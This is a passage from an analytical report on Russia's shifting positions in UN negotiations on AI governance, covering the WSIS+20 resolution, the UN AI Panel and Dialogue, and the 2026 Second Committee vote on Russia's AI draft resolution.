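| Final text, 17 December 2025 | "Welcoming the convening" of the summit that adopted them |

Neither the November draft (United Nations, 2025) nor the 3 December draft (United Nations, 2025) incorporated Russia's edit. The change came in the last two weeks before the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting text without a vote as resolution 80/173.

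In the final wording of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), states welcome the fact that the summit took place and record that it adopted the two texts, but do not reaffirm either. This wording leaves out Russia's phrase but achieves most of its purpose. It is unclear how much of this was Russia's doing. Argentina had also dissociated itself, and the United States had by then turned against the UN's new AI bodies, so Russia was probably not the only government that preferred the weaker wording.

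The paragraph on the human rights office also changed in Russia's favour. In the final text, states only "note" the office's efforts to advise on technology, and the reference to an advisory service is gone.

Yet in paragraph 25 of the resolution, states still call overcoming digital divides fundamental to achieving the Compact's "objective and commitments" and the UN's development goals. This is close to the implementation language Russia had wanted to avoid, but Russia let it pass without demanding a vote. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of Russia and other post-Soviet states, described the resolution as taking account of new frameworks such as the Compact.

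Russia was willing to reuse old wording when it agreed with the content. It had asked for a paragraph against unilateral sanctions, citing earlier WSIS texts as its source, and the final resolution contains a similar one.

The resolution kept the two AI projects that Russia had questioned, but in a modified form. According to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the resolution calls on a working group of UN agencies to map existing AI training schemes and then fill the gaps, including through research programmes and a fellowship for officials. CADE says some states had supported the projects as a way to build skills, while others feared duplication, so the mapping looks like a compromise.

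## From criticism to sponsorship: Russia and the UN's AI panel and dialogue

At the 2024 summit, Vershinin also complained about "additional review mechanisms with unclear mandates". If he meant the Panel and the Dialogue, Russia had completely reversed its position by November 2026, when it sponsored a resolution supporting both. If he meant something else, its position changed much less.

Vershinin did not name the mechanisms, but the AI bodies are a plausible target because in September 2024 they had unclear mandates and no terms of reference. Russia had also told the Compact's drafters in February 2024 that it saw no urgent need for supranational bodies to regulate AI and that existing institutions should handle the follow-up.

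But "review" describes the follow-up to the summit, such as the high-level review of the Compact, better than it describes either body. The Panel summarises research and the Dialogue is a meeting, and neither checks what governments have done. Two weeks later, Chumakov listed the provisions that Russia rejected and did not include the AI bodies.

Vershinin was probably complaining about follow-up arrangements in general. He may have had the AI bodies in mind too, but neither his speech nor Chumakov's shows it. Russia had not yet endorsed the two bodies either, and its support came gradually.

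### From silence to support

Russia first had a chance to oppose the AI panel and dialogue on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. Any state could have demanded a vote, but none did. The UN summary of the meeting records no Russian statement. The EU's speaker said he was pleased by the consensus.

Russia appears to have joined the consensus on the two bodies by staying silent, although it had dissociated itself from the text that called for them. Resolution 79/325 even begins by recalling the Pact and the Assembly's decision in it to establish the Panel.

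This is consistent with what Vershinin said about dissociation. He had insisted that nobody could carry disputed provisions into other UN documents without new agreement among all member states. Resolution 79/325 was such an agreement, so Russia could support the bodies without retracting anything it had said about the Compact. Later that year, in the WSIS+20 talks, Russia cited the Panel as a reason not to start another UN research programme on AI.

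The General Assembly voted on the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against and only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Russia therefore either voted yes or was among the 72 of 193 member states that did not vote. A yes vote is much more likely, because Russia had nominated one of the 40.

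WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as an expert in AI regulation, ethics and governance. Ukraine abstained because of him. Its delegate supported the Panel itself, and Ukraine had joined an EU statement welcoming it, but the delegate expressed "serious reservations" about Neznamov. He said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest.

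Neznamov's bank job does not disqualify him under resolution 79/325, which excludes UN staff but not employees of governments or state companies. Members have to declare such interests, so the important questions are whether he did so fully and whether his colleagues can manage the conflict. Britain's delegate raised a related point that day without singling out any member, urging the experts to agree on procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

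The US delegate objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Russia also invokes sovereignty, but by 2026 it was concluding that governments should discuss AI at the UN.

At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alimov argued that AI belongs at the UN because states are equal there. This is true of voting in the General Assembly. The argument also suits Russia, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries that have written their own AI principles. It may also appeal to governments with no large AI companies and little influence outside the UN.

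The argument applies less well to the two AI bodies, because the Panel's members do not represent their governments and nobody votes in the Dialogue. If Russia wanted the equality of states to affect decisions, it needed a body where states vote, and it took its draft resolution to one that autumn.

### What the Russian draft contains

The draft has 13 paragraphs. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). All but Burkina Faso had also sponsored the failed amendment to the Pact.

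Its stated purpose is to take stock of the first annual cycle of the Panel and the Dialogue "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that member states support them, РАПСИ reports, citing Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative to the UN. The intergovernmental review is the more distinctive aim, because experts write the Panel's report and the Dialogue is partly multi-stakeholder, while only governments can negotiate and vote on a committee resolution.

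According to the Russian mission, the draft builds on what states agreed about AI in the Compact and in resolution 79/325. A year earlier, the mission had written in the margin of the WSIS+20 draft that Russia "has not joined" the Compact. Russia now seems to treat the Compact's AI provisions as separable from the rest, which resolution 79/325 makes easier by repeating their main commitments. Chumakov did not say whether the new draft "reaffirms" the Compact or only "takes note" of it, a distinction that mattered to Russia in 2025.

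Most of the content that Russian officials emphasise is about development. In the draft, states affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. They also stress:

- building up countries' technological capacity
- technology transfer
- preserving cultural and linguistic diversity
- strengthening digital sovereignty
- overcoming digital divides

Chumakov also says the draft calls for preventing a few states and corporations from monopolising AI, according to RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). Russia had already raised monopolies during the Compact negotiations, but its complaint now covers states as well as companies, which makes it easier to read as a complaint about the United States.

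Russian experts close to the Foreign Ministry make a similar argument at greater length. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy who heads the International Information Security School, cites a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, on the dominance of a few multinational companies. She argues these companies hold most of the resources and infrastructure, so their decisions in effect set the rules. That is her own view, but it explains why a government might connect digital sovereignty with market concentration. If the companies already set the rules, a state that wants to set its own needs technology it controls.

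The draft covers only non-military AI, as resolution 79/325 does. Russia voted against a 2025 Assembly resolution on military AI, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its paper for the Secretary-General, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, Russia called the subject important but wanted it discussed in specialised forums.

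### What Russia cut, and how states voted

Chumakov told the Second Committee that Russia had worked hard to meet other delegations' concerns. He mentioned complaints that the earlier text set up parallel negotiations, quoted the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue selectively, and paid too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages and added proposals from various regional groups while keeping the focus on developing countries.

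The complaint about selective quotation concerns the co-chairs' summary, which delegations do not negotiate. A sentence in it may therefore reflect what a few speakers said in Geneva. If the Assembly repeats that sentence in a resolution, it becomes wording that the UN has adopted, and delegations will cite it in later talks. Russia had warned against much the same thing in 2024, when Vershinin objected to selective quotation of international law and to copying disputed provisions into new documents.

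The concessions did not produce a consensus. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. The Russian mission counted 42. РАПСИ, Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) repeat that number, but all three rely on Chumakov or his mission, so they are not independent sources. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47.

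It is unclear whether 42 or 47 abstentions is correct. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution at the same session, so its writer may have copied the number from one vote to the other. But with 47 abstentions, the AI vote would total 183 delegations, in line with EconoTimes' totals of 184 for the trade text and 183 for a text on sand and dust storms. With 42, it would total only 178. The result is the same either way, because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

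EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but it must have taken place by 24 November New York time, because RT published the result at 7:25 a.m. in Moscow on the 25th, which was 11:25 p.m. on the 24th at UN headquarters.

Russia won 58% of the yes and no votes, but the 79 governments in favour make up only 41% of the UN's members. *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. This group is far broader than the seven states on Russia's side in the 2024 vote on the no-action motion, but the questions were so different that comparing the tallies reveals little about whether Russia's general standing has changed.

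The vote on Russia's draft also does not measure support for the Panel. At least 38 of the 117 states that voted in February to appoint the Panel's members did not vote for the draft, which was meant to support the Panel. The EU opposed the draft although it had repeatedly welcomed the Panel, while the United States opposed both the Panel and the draft.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. As of 5 December, there was no report of a vote. If governments vote as they did in committee, the Assembly will adopt the draft.

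### The objections and Russia's answers

Western delegations mostly criticised the draft's timing and procedure, while Chumakov accused them of hiding their real reasons. His replies were general, but they can be matched roughly to the objections that EconoTimes reports:

| Delegation | Objection | Russia's nearest answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches | Russia addressed complaints about the emphasis on open source |
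| Ireland, for the EU | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before talks on its substance | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text lacks consensus | Russia did not set out to split the consensus on AI |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Mainly procedural concerns | Russia addressed complaints about parallel negotiations |

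The American objection is about neutrality between technologies, such as open-source and proprietary software. Resolution 79/325 already lists open source among the topics for the Dialogue. Further cuts would probably not have won the vote of the United States, which had called both bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate nine months earlier.

The EU's objection is harder to answer. Ireland probably had in mind the review of the Compact and the intergovernmental consultations on AI that will feed into it in 2027. If a resolution adopted in autumn 2026 emphasised technology transfer and digital sovereignty, Russia could enter those consultations with wording a majority had already approved. Russia's reply that the draft duplicates nothing may be correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a resolution can influence a negotiation without duplicating it.

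The Assembly can still take a view before the consultations start. States often try to shape a negotiation in advance, and before the talks on resolution 79/325, the EU itself asked for the two bodies' design to include human rights and the multi-stakeholder approach. Russia could also say it is reasonable for governments to comment on the first annual cycle once it ends.

Britain was right that there was no consensus, but the Second Committee does not need one, and it decided 12 of the 13 texts at that session by recorded vote. The split matters more for the draft's later use, because when delegations cite it, 57 governments can reply that they voted against it. Delegations can cite earlier resolutions on civilian AI, including resolution 79/325 and a US-led text of March 2024, as agreed by everyone because the Assembly adopted them without a vote.

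Chumakov gave two rather different accounts of the opposition. РАПСИ reports that he described the consultations as respectful and the exchanges among delegations as professional. Kommersant quotes him as saying that Western states were slyly covering their position with various tricks to delay important decisions. He said they really objected to prioritizing aid for developing countries and to expressing concern about the concentration of technology.

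Chumakov's account may be partly true. Governments whose companies lead in AI have an interest in keeping technology transfer out of UN texts, and Canada described its objections as only "mainly" procedural. But Chumakov offered no evidence about motives, and his account fits Paraguay less well, since it also voted no but is not a leading AI power.

Mexico and Zambia do not fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. Mexico voted yes but called on states to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. It evidently saw some risk that a resolution praising the bodies could also be used to steer them. Mexico had spoken against considering Russia's amendment in 2024, so its vote suggests that a government can distrust Russia's procedural approach and still like the resolution's development content.

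Zambia, which had helped lead the Compact negotiations, abstained for a more practical reason. It said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. The criticism is awkward for a resolution that its sponsor presents as help for such countries, because a government that cannot afford to send experts to the UN gains little from an equal right to speak there.

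The Russian mission nevertheless claimed that the draft's provisions had appeared for the first time in a single text backed by most of the states "interested in developing their own digital capabilities". That qualification makes the claim almost impossible to check, since a government that abstained or voted no may be just as interested. Cuba argued for the draft more simply, saying that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it.

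### Human rights and sovereignty: the draft compared with 2024

According to Kommersant, the draft states that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Russia had complained sharply about human rights in the 2024 summit documents, but its objection was to a stronger role for the UN human rights office. The sentence in the draft sets a general standard and does not assign any institution to apply it.

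The wording also resembled that of the US-led resolution of March 2024. In it, the Assembly stressed respect for human rights at every stage, from an AI system's design to its use, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 120 other states backed that resolution, and Russia let it pass without asking for a vote. By including such similar wording, Russia gave Western delegations one less reason to object and conceded very little.

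The sovereignty language changed more. In 2024 Russia wanted states to reaffirm non-interference, which mainly limits what the UN and other governments may do. Russian diplomats instead emphasised digital sovereignty when describing the new draft, and presented it alongside technology transfer and capacity building. A government could therefore support it as a way to develop its own AI industry without endorsing Russia's views on foreign criticism. The Group of 77 had asked for something similar during the Compact negotiations.

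A government that wants to censor online content can still invoke digital sovereignty as easily as non-interference, and a general sentence about human rights would not stop it.

The vote also creates a difficulty for Russia, which has held since 2024 that nobody may reuse provisions that lack consensus. If the Assembly adopts Russia's draft over continued Western objections, the disputed passages on technology could count as such provisions. Russia would then contradict its own position by citing them in later negotiations.
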